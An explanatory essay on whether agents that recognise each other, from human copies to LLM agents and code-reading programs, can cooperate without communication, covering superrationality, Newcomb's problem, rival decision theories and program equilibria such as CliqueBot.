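# Whether agents that recognise one another can cooperate without communication and avoid costly conflict

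## What goes wrong between capable agents, and what is recognition meant to fix?

Two agents that can tell they are alike, or can read how the other makes its decisions, may reach an outcome that is good for both where the standard analysis predicts a loss for both. They would not need to talk, sign a contract or expect to deal with each other again. This idea, cooperation through mutual recognition, comes from game theory and decision theory and goes back at least to the 1980s. For most of that time it was something of a curiosity, because people hardly ever meet an exact copy of themselves. Software agents do, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents dealing with one another today commonly run on the same family of models.

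The underlying interaction, or *base game*, consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the games below, two players choose once, simultaneously. A *strategy* may be a single action or a lottery over actions. Payoffs include everything a player cares about, so a kind player's payoffs already reflect its concern for others. The player is often a program acting for the person or organisation that chose it, called its *principal*. The agent a player faces, whether rival or partner, is its *co-player*.

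### One equilibrium, and a bad one

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Each player can Cooperate or Defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player always gets one more point by defecting than by cooperating: 4 instead of 3 if the co-player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Two players who both see this will defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses the same payoffs and describes two charitable funds with a similar problem. Each has $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whoever spends it, and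 each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town at 3. So each fund spends its money on its own town and gets 30,000 units, although each would have gotten 40,000 if both had given to climate charities.

Mutual defection is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone, and it is the only one this game has. It is not *Pareto-optimal*. That word applies to an outcome when no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody, and (3,3) is better than (1,1) for both. The lopsided outcomes (4,0) and (0,4) are Pareto-optimal, which shows how little the word promises. They do fail another standard. An outcome is *individually rational* if it gives each player at least what that player can secure when the others try to hold it down. For two players this floor is

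$$v_i = \min_{\sigma_{-i}} \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, \sigma_{-i}),$$

where $\sigma_{-i}$ is the co-player's strategy, $a_i$ is player $i$'s reply and $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the harshest thing a co-player can do is defect, and the best reply then pays 1. The floor is 1, and the victim's 0 lies below it.

An agent can be superb at responding to its surroundings and still land in a bad equilibrium, because in an equilibrium everyone is already responding as well as possible, as Caspar Oesterheld told the podcaster Daniel Filan in a 2023 interview. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports this point with evidence from language models. It put six models into four one-shot dilemmas with instructions to maximise their own points, and the modern models defected nearly every time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

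Agents can also fail to cooperate when their goals are nearly identical. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its half, and the overall quality is the lower of the two. Each agent earns the overall quality plus a small bonus, which is 4 for the agent that chose the lower level, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and so on until both choose 0 and get 2. This is the game's only equilibrium, even though both agents care mostly about quality.

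### Several equilibria, none singled out

The anti-coordination game pays each player 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose alike.

| Anti-coordination | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two people walking towards each other on a narrow pavement play something like this game, if A and B are the two sides of the pavement. Both (A,B) and (B,A) are equilibria and Pareto-optimal, and neither player cares which one they reach, so their interests don't conflict. But the players can't work out from the game alone which one it will be. This is the problem of *equilibrium selection*. *Miscoordination* is the loss that results when players follow strategies belonging to different equilibria.

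Players who can't tell their roles apart can each toss a coin to choose between A and B. They then succeed half the time, and this is a third equilibrium, worth 1/2 to each. It is also the least an individually rational player would accept, since tossing a coin yields 1/2 on average whatever the co-player does. Oesterheld told Filan that if the players can try repeatedly, the best symmetric solution is to keep randomising until their choices differ, which takes two attempts on average. Filan doubted that people do this, since in his experience they keep switching sides at the same time.

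A convention would settle the matter at once, provided both players have the same one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how AI systems can fail when they interact, includes an experiment on this with two copies of GPT-3.5, by now a very old model. The experimenters trained one copy on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, which require pulling over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which require pulling over to the left. The two copies blocked the way in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The survey predicts that such failures between agents with the same goal will ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling one another. It does not predict this for conflict between agents with different aims, which it says may get worse.

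### Each player holds out for its favourite

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each can Dare or Swerve.

| Chicken | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Here too there are two equilibria in which the players do different things, but now the row player prefers (5,1) and the column player prefers (1,5). In a third equilibrium, each player Dares with probability 1/6. On average, each then gets 8/3 and they crash once in 36 encounters. Both swerving is Pareto-optimal and gives each player 3, well above the floor, which is again 1. But it is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 5 by Daring while the other swerves.

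Suppose each driver in Chicken plays its part in the equilibrium it likes best. Both Dare, and both get −9. This is miscoordination again, since the drivers are following different equilibria. Unlike the people on the pavement, however, each driver has a reason to insist on its preferred equilibrium, and the result is a fight that is worse for each of them than giving way would have been.

With these payoffs, the players can compromise by both swerving or by letting a public coin decide who Dares, and either way each gets 3 on average. When the payoffs are unequal, there is no longer an obvious compromise. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, an essay on what happens when rival developers release their own AI agents, works through a repeated game of Chicken with unequal payoffs. Taking turns gives one player 1.75 a round and the other 0.5. Equalising their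 payoffs would take twelve rounds of one outcome for every seven of the other. The player better able to hurt its opponent might feel entitled to more than either arrangement gives it. Two companies could therefore each train agents to be "fair", each in a defensible sense, and the agents could still end up in a destructive conflict when they meet.

Differing beliefs can do the same damage. In the essay's model of a threat, the target is unsure whether the threatener has committed itself. Suppose the target loses 2 units of value by giving in and 10 if the threat is carried out. It should give in only if it thinks the probability that the commitment is real is above 20%. A threatener who believes the target puts this probability at 50% will commit itself, expecting to win. If the target actually puts it at 10%, it refuses, and the threatener carries out a threat that leaves both worse off.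 If both had started from the same probability, and known that they did, the threatener would have predicted the refusal.

### The usual remedies

Talking is the easiest remedy, and it is enough in the anti-coordination game, where one player announces A, the other takes B, and neither has a reason to lie. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, talk alone does not help, because Defect still has a higher payoff whatever the players have promised. In Chicken, each player wants to be the one who announces Dare.

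Stronger remedies change the game. Tewolde and colleagues compared four of them, and each is easy to follow in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

- **Repeated play.** Players cooperate until someone defects, and defect ever after. A defector gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so with the payoffs above cooperation holds if the chance of another round is always at least 1/3. The players must meet again, and must not know which round is the last.
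- **Reputation.** Partners change, but each new one sees how a player has behaved before. This takes a reliable record and the prospect of further games with somebody.
- **A mediator.** Players may hand their choice to a third party that has published its plan: cooperate for both if both delegate, defect on behalf of a lone delegator. Both then do best to delegate. They need a third party that they trust and that can act for them.
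- **A contract.** If a lone defector must pay its victim 2, cooperating pays more whatever the co-player does (3 against 2, or 2 against 1). Someone has to enforce the payment, and the payoff has to be a thing that one player can hand to another.

Often one of these conditions is missing. Conitzer and Oesterheld note, for example, that a nuclear war is fought only once. Even where the conditions hold, cooperation is not guaranteed. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four remedies can sustain mutual cooperation in equilibrium (reputation only if the record is full enough), but universal defection remains an equilibrium under each. They also tested mixed groups of language models, scoring them from 0 for universal defection to 1 for universal cooperation. The groups averaged 0.80 with contracts, 0.70 with mediators, 0.59 with repetition, and 0.32 and 0.23 with the two versions of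 reputation.

Repetition also brings the selection problem into a game that did not have it. A *folk theorem* is a result about which payoffs some equilibrium can sustain, and in endlessly repeated games these are roughly all the individually rational ones. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) gives the example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 70% of the time. With the payoffs above, they would average 2.1 and 3.3, and neither could gain by deviating if the punishment were mutual defection. In a symmetric game, most people would choose (3,3) instead. Oesterheld told Filan that he worries much more about asymmetric games, where players may be able to enforce an equilibrium but it is still unclear which one to enforce.

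### Four grades of recognition

Recognition is supposed to work where these remedies are unavailable, by tying one player's choice to the other's. If two agents are certain to choose alike, only the outcomes on the diagonal of each table remain. These are 3 each or 1 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 3 each or −9 each in Chicken, so the better option is obvious. In the anti-coordination game, both remaining outcomes give 0. Two copies that reason identically to a definite answer will bump into each other every time, and their only chance of avoiding this is to randomise independently. So likeness could help with the bad equilibrium and the clash, but it is a handicap when the players need to differ.

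How closely the agents' choices are linked depends on what they know about each other. In the weakest case, an agent only believes that its co-player is similar. Superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's rule of choosing on the assumption that equally rational players facing the same problem choose alike, requires only this belief. An agent has stronger grounds to expect the same choice if it knows that its co-player is the same model. Kundu and colleagues note that two such agents are full copies only if they also share their instructions, the software that runs them as agents and the numerical precision of the model. Agents run by two customers of one AI company will rarely have all of that in common.

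A similarity score measures how alike the agents' decision-making is, regardless of their origins. Kundu and colleagues told language models that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to their own, with X ranging from 0 to 100. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, the agents observe a single number measuring how different their policies are. A mediator might supply it, or the agents might be able to see that the same code base produced them both. Its usefulness depends on whether it is credible and whether it measures similarity in the decision at hand.

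In the most transparent case, an agent can read its co-player's full code. The principals then play a *program game*, in which each submits a program that reads the other programs and then acts in the base game. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes this as a higher-level game among the agents' designers. A Nash equilibrium of this higher-level game is called a program equilibrium. Such transparency is rare and suits modern AI badly. As *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* points out, at least one neural network would have to take as input another network at least as large as itself, but most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

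All four grades are implausible for people but closer to routine for software, because software spreads by copying. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that different customers can start copies of one agent and send them to deal with each other. Kundu and colleagues add that users have strong reason to pick one of the few most capable models, and that even models from different companies have proved remarkably similar in their errors and in some of their strategic choices. Open code is also plausible in some settings. For example, donors to the two charitable funds might insist on seeing the software that spends their money. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats program games as a natural model for AI agents that transact with one another.

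In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld acknowledges that the difference from human affairs is one of degree, since outsiders can read organisations' rules and constitutions. He also sees two ways software agents may be worse off than people. First, two AI systems may meet without any shared conventions, which humans have had generations to settle on. Second, each new means of reaching a good equilibrium tends to create more equilibria to choose from.

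## Should an agent cooperate with a copy of itself without any agreement?

In *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966), the mathematician Anatol Rapoport made roughly this case for cooperating with a copy. The Prisoner's Dilemma looks the same from both sides, so if there is a uniquely rational choice, it is the same for both players. Two rational players will therefore either both cooperate, for payoffs of (3,3), or both defect, for payoffs of (1,1). Both prefer (3,3), so a rational player cooperates.

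In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) tries to explain why a player can learn about another's reasoning from its own. He compares the dilemma to long division. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire who divides 507 by 13 and gets 39 can be sure that a careful schoolboy in California will get 39 too, without communicating with him. If she first wrote 49 and then corrected it, her correction would change what she expects his answer to be, but not his answer. Hofstadter thinks players also work out the rational choice in a dilemma, and that equally rational players will reach the same one, even if the others have already sealed their answers in envelopes.

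Hofstadter calls players *superrational* if they are rational, count on one another to be rational, count on one another to count on this, and so on. In practice, a player can skip this chain of reasoning and simply notice that the players' situations are symmetric, then ask which choice would be better for it if everyone made that choice.

In 1983 Hofstadter tested this on twenty friends. Each sent him a single letter, C to cooperate or D to defect, which was played against all nineteen others. In each pair, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector matched with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate, but fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. None of the cooperators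 whose reasons he quotes had used the symmetry argument. One had tossed a coin, one said he would feel better cooperating, and one didn't want to be recorded in print as a defector.

Sidney Nagel, who defected, said he had lost sleep over the decision. He wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, because his choice would not affect anybody else's and defecting pays more whatever the others choose. This is the dominance argument, the standard case for defecting.

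Defenders of cooperation and defenders of defection can agree that the players will choose alike. Christoph Schmidt-Petri, who thinks defection is correct in the one-shot game, argues in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2005) that the symmetry of the game already implies this for any two players who maximise their payoffs. Since the players also choose alike when both defect, the symmetry argument for cooperation also needs the premise that a player may treat its own choice as determining whether both cooperate or both defect.

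### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Philosophers were already arguing about that step in another setting. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The contents are now fixed, so taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000 whatever she predicted, but the people who get the million are nearly always those who take only the closed box.

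In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975), the political scientist Steven Brams showed that making the payoffs of Newcomb's problem symmetric produces a Prisoner's Dilemma. He offered a way out of the dilemma that assumes both players' choices are predictable, with one player as leader and the other as follower. He also discussed what mutual predictability would mean for arms races and the overuse of common resources.

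Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two problems are the same. In his version, each of two prisoners may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other does not take the $1,000.

| Lewis's game | Leave it | Take it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 1,000,000, 1,000,000 | 0, 1,001,000 |
| Take it | 1,001,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This Prisoner's Dilemma is also a Newcomb problem for each prisoner, who can take a thousand and may also get a million that nothing they do now can affect. Only the predictor is missing, but one good way to predict what somebody will do is to put a replica of them in the same situation and watch. Lewis allows the replica to be an atom-by-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or a poor replica such as another person in the same predicament. The prisoner in the next cell is a replica of this last kind.

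Three decision theories give different accounts of what to do here. Let $u(a,b)$ be the agent's payoff when it does $a$ and its co-player does $b$. The theories differ only in the probability they attach to $b$:

$$V_{\text{causal}}(a)=\sum_b P(b)\,u(a,b)$$

$$V_{\text{evidential}}(a)=\sum_b P(b\mid a)\,u(a,b)$$

$$V_{\text{functional}}(a)=\sum_b P(b\mid \mathrm{do}(f=a))\,u(a,b)$$

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should consider only what its act causes. Its act does not change what a separate copy does, so $P(b)$ is the same whether the agent cooperates or defects. With the payoffs of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting then yields exactly 1 more than cooperating. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should consider what its act indicates. If the co-player is an exact copy, cooperating indicates a payoff of 3 and defecting a payoff of 1, so the agent cooperates.

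*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a third view, which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, written $f$ above, that several physical systems may be computing at once. On this view, an agent should ask which output would have the best results if every system computing the function produced it. The paper gives the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. It makes no sense to suppose that they give different sums. In the same way, a functional decision theorist never considers defecting while its twin cooperates, so it cooperates.

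The evidential and functional theories agree about exact copies but not about every correlation. In the smoking lesion problem, which goes back to Brian Skyrms, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard evidential view, an agent should refrain because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes, since the lesion isn't computing anyone's decision. Similarly, if two agents' choices are merely correlated, an evidential theorist may cooperate, but a functional theorist will not unless the two agents are running the same reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some refined versions of evidential theory recommend smoking, and also taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. One of these versions rests on the idea that an agent who already knows its own inclinations learns nothing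 further from acting on them. By Lewis's equivalence between Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, such an agent would defect against its twin.

Functional decision theory also has a gap. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) objects that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find out what depends on its decision function. That would require something like a formal theory of logical causation. The answer seems obvious for an exact copy, but it is unclear what it would mean for two different programs that often agree to be computing the same function.

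### How alike is alike enough?

Agents are rarely exact copies, so suppose that the co-player matches an agent's choice with probability $p$ and does the opposite otherwise. Call the payoffs $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting alone and $S$ for being the one exploited. An agent who takes its choice as evidence expects $pR+(1-p)S$ from cooperating and $pP+(1-p)T$ from defecting. Cooperating is better if

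$$p(R-P) > (1-p)(T-S), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{T-S}{T-S+R-P}.$$

Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. Cooperating is then worth more than defecting when the correlation between the players' decisions is above 2/3. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers players whose decisions are 80% correlated. At that level, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.6. At 60%, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.2, so the agent should defect.

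In any Prisoner's Dilemma the threshold lies between 1/2 and 1. It is low when an agent gains little by defecting alone and loses a lot if both defect. In Lewis's game it is only 0.5005, because the thousand is small compared with the million.

Fischer, Rubenstein and Levin (2022) stress in *Vaccination-hesitancy and global warming* that $p$ is the probability that both players make the same choice, not the probability that the co-player will cooperate. Suppose a co-player cooperates 90% of the time regardless of what the agent does. It matches a cooperator 90% of the time but a defector only 10% of the time, and the right response to it is to defect. Lewis deals with unequal cases like this by averaging the two probabilities. With the payoffs used here, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and the co-player's cooperation raises it by 3, so the agent should cooperate only if doing so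 raises the probability that the co-player cooperates by more than 1/3. Being told that another agent is "X% similar", as Kundu and colleagues told their language models, does not settle whether this condition holds.

The psychologist Ilan Fischer believes that people decide this way. Fischer and Savranevski (2023), in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, tested the idea on 504 students. Pairs of strangers sat side by side and guessed whether strings of symbols recorded a basketball player's shots or the tosses of a coin. For the last six of the twelve strings, they could see each other's guesses. The students then went to separate cubicles and played a game once for money. Before learning the result, each marked on a line how similar their partner's thinking seemed to their own.

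The Prisoner's Dilemma had a threshold of 0.61 for some pairs and 0.83 for others. In the first version 73.6% of students cooperated, and in the second 43.5% did. Across both versions, 64.5% of those who rated their partner in the upper half of the line cooperated, compared with 46.8% of those who rated their partner in the lower half. In Chicken the figures were 77.5% and 51.1%.

These results fit the formula, but they would also fit simpler explanations. The experimenters raised the threshold by making mutual defection pay 12 instead of 4, which also gives people an ordinary reason to worry less about mutual defection. When Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) raised only the payoff for mutual cooperation in a one-shot dilemma, cooperation rose from 23% to 60%, and participants correctly expected others to cooperate more. Someone who likes to cooperate with probable cooperators would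 behave this way without treating their own choice as evidence of what others will do. The similarity ratings are also hard to interpret because the students gave them after choosing, and a student who had just trusted a stranger may have wanted to see that stranger as similar.

An earlier experiment by Fischer, with 215 undergraduates, avoids this last problem by inducing a sense of high or low similarity beforehand. At a threshold of 0.63, cooperation was 59% with high similarity and 33% with low. At 0.8, it was 34% and 25%. So similarity seems to make people cooperate more. It is much less clear whether it works through anything like the calculation above or just makes them like each other.

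### When identical choices are a disaster

In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, a trillionaire writes to twenty people who don't know one another's identities. Each may send a telegram. If exactly one person does, that person wins a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. If all twenty reason their way to the same definite answer, they either all send a telegram or all hold back, so nobody wins.

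The players can still follow the same rule if the rule is to roll a die. If each sends a telegram with probability $p$, the probability that exactly one arrives is $20p(1-p)^{19}$. This peaks at about 38% when $p=1/20$, which gives each player just under a 2% chance of winning. The dice have to be independent, because two copies of a program that draw their random numbers from the same seed will roll the same number and make the same choice.

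Many people object that someone who rolls badly has nothing to lose by sending a telegram anyway. Hofstadter replies that a player who would do this never really decided to abide by the die. The symmetry argument also applies here, since anyone who gives in to the temptation can expect the other unlucky players to do the same, so that all twenty send telegrams.

Randomising can even be best in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kuhn (1997, revised 2025) calls a dilemma "pure" if no independent randomising beats mutual cooperation. In a symmetric game this requires $R \ge (T+S)/2$. The example game meets this condition, since 3 is greater than 2. But if a lone defector got 10 instead of 4, two superrational players who each cooperated with probability $q$ would each expect $1+8q-6q^2$. This is highest at $q=2/3$, where each expects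 about 3.67, compared with 3 from certain cooperation. Superrational players therefore choose the best common strategy, which in only some games is to cooperate every time.

### Where the argument is fragile

No two situations are identical in every detail, so the argument needs some account of which details matter. Gloor (2017), in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell*, proposes that two agents face the same problem if the variables relevant to the decision are alike, above all the payoffs they expect from each option, and not details such as the colour of a button. This is sensible, but it gives little help when the players' payoffs differ, because it is then not obvious what would make two actions "the same". Fischer and Savranevski suggest first identifying the outcomes that look most alike, perhaps by how close the payoffs are, which requires a judgment call before the calculation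 can start.

The most ambitious application of this idea is to agents that can never make contact. Leslie (1991) imagines an exact double in an unreachable half of the universe. If he wants a bird killed over there, he only needs to throw a stone at one here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it just as good as causing for getting things done. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* extends the idea to distant agents who reason as we do but want different things. It argues that each should give some weight to what the others value, because the others will then probably do the same. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) also studies this kind of cooperation. An agent in this position can never check whether the others exist, how they reason or what they want, so it can only estimate $p$ by theorising.

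Near-copies are difficult for a related reason. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* notes that the literature on Newcomb's problem discusses them only informally. The threshold specifies how large $p$ must be but not how to estimate it. General agreement between two agents is poor evidence that they will agree here, because they might give the same answer to nearly every question and still differ on whether to exploit each other.

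Similarity between players can also spread doubt. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a game in which twenty people each sit before a button. Pushing it pays $100 for certain. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player to whom it seems obvious that nobody should push may still notice a slight hesitation, infer that the others are hesitating too, become more worried, infer that they are as well, and finally push. A slight hesitation shouldn't be enough to justify pushing, because if the others choose independently, holding back has the higher expected payoff as long as each of them has less than about an 11% chance of pushing. But a player who treats their own hesitation as evidence about the other nineteen will reach an estimate of 11% sooner than one who doesn't, and Hofstadter suspects that cleverer players go from hesitating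 to pushing faster.

An agent that knows the symmetry argument may try to exploit it by defecting, expecting the argument to persuade the others to cooperate. Hofstadter answers that the others can think of this too. He compares the situation to two concerts on the same night. You want to hear A, and you hope that Jane, whose taste is just like yours, will go to B and report back. But the more her taste resembles yours, the more likely she is to choose A. In the same way, defecting undermines your reason for expecting the others to cooperate.

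This answer works when both agents reason alike, but it doesn't help a cooperator whose co-player has thought one step further, or one that has misjudged its co-player. Such a cooperator gets 0 and the exploiter gets 4. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, functional agents defect against anyone who doesn't share their decision function, such as a causal decision theorist. That is the right policy, but it requires them to be able to tell who shares their decision function.

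### The causal theorist's reply

Lewis holds that defecting is rational even if both players know they are perfectly alike and are certain they will decide alike, because a player who defects is better off than that player would have been by cooperating.

Suppose a friend wants one of the copies to do well and can see the choice sealed in the other's envelope. If the envelope contains C, the friend hopes their copy has chosen D, which gets it 4 instead of 3. If the envelope contains D, the friend still hopes for D, which gets it 1 instead of 0. The copy knows in advance that a better-informed friend would want it to defect in either case, and it would be strange if knowing less made cooperating the better choice.

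The case for defecting compares only the options open to an agent in its own situation. If its copy cooperates, the agent gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting; if its copy defects, it gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gains a point either way. The usual objection is that copies who cooperate get 3 each, while copies who defect get only 1. On this view, that objection compares agents in different situations, and the cooperators did better only because their partners cooperated.

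Causal theorists add that a game can reward irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a predictor who pays people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, which wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to make decisions. They reply that Newcomb's predictor responds to what people choose, however they arrive at it, so anybody can get the million by predictably taking one box. They also think that calling one-boxing irrational assumes the very point in dispute. Schmidt-Petri suggests, on behalf of causal theorists, that cooperating feels right because it is right when the game repeats indefinitely. He thinks people who favour one box have the correct answer to that repeated game.

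Hofstadter shows that a player can't reasonably expect to defect while its copy cooperates, but Lewis can accept that without giving up this reply. They disagree about whether an agent should hold its copy's choice fixed when comparing its options. Evidence about which agents end up richer won't settle this, since both sides accept that evidence.

### What should a principal build?

The person who builds the agent can often avoid the question. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even a causal decision theorist would bind itself to take one box if it could do so before the prediction, because the commitment would then cause the million to be there. Similarly, an agent that commits to cooperating before it is copied causes both copies to cooperate. If it waits until afterwards, its commitment binds only itself, and on causal grounds it again has no reason to make one. Armstrong, in *Anthropic decision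 theory* (2011), makes a similar point about agents that never interact. A causal agent would not adopt a disposition to cooperate with the others, but a common ancestor would want all of them to have it.

A principal, such as a company that runs both agents, is in the same position as the ancestor. If the company cares about the agents' combined payoff, the outcome is worth 6 to it when both cooperate, 4 when only one does and 2 when neither does. Its design determines both choices, so on any of the three theories it should build agents that cooperate.

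Two separate principals have a harder problem. If their programs can't learn anything about each other, the principals are playing the Prisoner's Dilemma through them, and each does best to submit a program that defects. This changes once a program can respond to what it learns about its co-player. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* adopts the principals' viewpoint for this reason, and notes a similar shift in David Gauthier's 1989 work. The principals are in an ordinary strategic situation, where each chooses a program by its effects. A principal who replaces a conditional cooperator with a defector may now cause the other program to defect, and even a causal decision theorist has to take that effect into account, though a philosopher may still insist that the best program to build is one that will act irrationally.

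## How can programs that read each other's code sustain cooperation?

When two programs can read each other before they act, a principal's choice of program affects what its co-player does. Formally, each of two principals picks a program from a set that both know, without seeing the other's pick. Let $\pi_1(\pi_2)$ be the action that program $\pi_1$ takes after reading program $\pi_2$. Principal 1 then gets

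$$U_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)=u_1\big(\pi_1(\pi_2),\ \pi_2(\pi_1)\big),$$

where $u_1$ is its payoff in the base game, and principal 2's payoff has the same form. In a program equilibrium $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$, neither principal gains by switching programs alone. For principal 1 this means

$$U_1(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)\ \ge\ U_1(\pi_1,\pi_2^*)\quad\text{for every available }\pi_1.$$

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and requires every program to stop and output an action, whatever program it reads. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), which named the concept, guarantees this by using a programming language without loops.

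The principals have to submit programs because no game can offer every possible way of responding to the other player's strategy. Wärneryd (2009) proves this in *Observable Strategies*. Suppose a set contained every rule for responding to the rules in that set. The rule "do the opposite of what the other rule does when it plays against itself" would differ from each rule in the set in at least one case, so the set didn't contain every rule. A program written to follow this rule would run the other program against a copy of itself and then do the opposite. It would run forever if it played against its own copy, so principals may not submit it.

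*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a similar trap in everyday commerce. Two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. The shops can escape the trap if each responds to the text of the other's advertisement instead of the resulting price.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

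Two programs that each choose a move in the Prisoner's Dilemma by predicting the other's would go on predicting each other forever, as Howard (1988) points out in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. His solution is a program that compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee had found the same solution in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard discovered just as his own was going to print. It appears again in Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) and in Tennenholtz's paper, and is now usually called CliqueBot.

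Suppose both principals submit CliqueBot, with the same payoffs as before. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each principal gets 3. If one principal submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects. The principal who switched gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, at least 2 less than with CliqueBot. Even a clever program can't avoid this loss, because CliqueBot checks only whether the texts are identical.

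The dominance argument for defecting therefore doesn't apply to choosing a program, because a principal can't make its program defect without changing the program's text. Howard imagined a tournament with five CliqueBots and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays every other program once. With his payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, each defector scores 9 and each CliqueBot scores 13.

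A program can't recognise its own text by storing a full copy of itself, since that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard solves this by writing the program in two halves, a list of instructions followed by the same list in quotation marks. The instructions check that the other program's first half matches the quoted text, and that its second half is that text again in quotation marks. Only an exact copy passes both checks. Howard included a working 37-line version in BASIC. Tennenholtz avoids the problem with a programming language in which the keyword MY PROGRAM stands for the program's own text.

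### Sustaining other outcomes

The same method works in any base game. By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it is individually rational and the players can produce it by choosing their actions independently, with or without randomising.

For two players, the proof begins by choosing any such outcome as the target. Both principals then submit the following program:

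1. If the other program's text differs from this one, play whatever holds the other player to its floor, the least it can secure for itself.
2. Otherwise, play this player's part in the target outcome.

If both principals submit this program, they get the target outcome. A principal that submits anything else gets at most its floor, and the target outcome gives it at least that much, so neither gains by deviating. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a principal less than its floor, because it could always submit a program that ignores the other one and plays the lottery that guarantees the floor. With more than two principals, the program contains a separate punishment for each possible deviator.

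In Chicken, for example, each player could submit a program that swerves when it meets its copy and Dares otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submits any other program faces an opponent that is certain to Dare, and gets at most 1. Mutual swerving is therefore an equilibrium of the game between programs, although it isn't one in Chicken itself.

The second instruction also lets copies choose differently in the anti-coordination game. Tennenholtz's programs have identical texts, but each receives a number that identifies its player, so the text can specify A for player 1 and B for player 2. This requires somebody to number the players.

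Tennenholtz's theorem leaves out some attractive outcomes, because his programs randomise separately. Kalai and colleagues give this example:

| Fight or relinquish | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Relinquish | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can secure 2 by fighting. If exactly one of them fights, and each is equally likely to be that one, they get 5 each on average. Programs that toss separate coins can't guarantee this, because sometimes both will fight and sometimes neither will. If they treat both players alike, their best strategy is to fight with probability 5/8, which gives each player an average of only 3.125.

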